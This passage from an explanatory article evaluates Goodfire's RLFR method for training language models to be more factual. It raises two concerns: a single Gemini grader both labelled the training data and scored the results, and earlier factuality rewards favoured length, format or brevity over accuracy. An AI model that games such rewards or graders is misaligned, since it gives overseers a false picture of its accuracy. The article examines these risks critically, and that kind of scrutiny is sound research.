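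Gemini's role is harder to assess because it both labelled the data for all four probes and graded the final results. If it consistently accepts a certain kind of wrong correction, the probes will learn to reward those corrections and the evaluation will count them as successes. Goodfire's researchers spot-checked over 500 examples by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. The share of caught errors that were resolved rose from 17% to 52%. This increase is large enough that much of it is probably real, but its exact size depends on one grader.

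Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath think techniques like RLFR are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with them by The Cognitive Revolution.

No independent team appears to have replicated RLFR, and a replication is needed because similar methods have not held up well. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five other ways of training models to be more factual, and none of the published results held up in full. When they applied all five to the same Llama model, none clearly improved on the untrained version. Some of these failures may come from the reproductions, one of which used only a tenth of the original training. But several rewards favoured length, format or brevity over accuracy, and the choice of judge and evidence source changed the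 scores more than any training method did. The number of claims stayed stable under RLFR, which eases the concern about length. The concern about the judge still applies fully, so a replication should use people or a different model to grade the answers.
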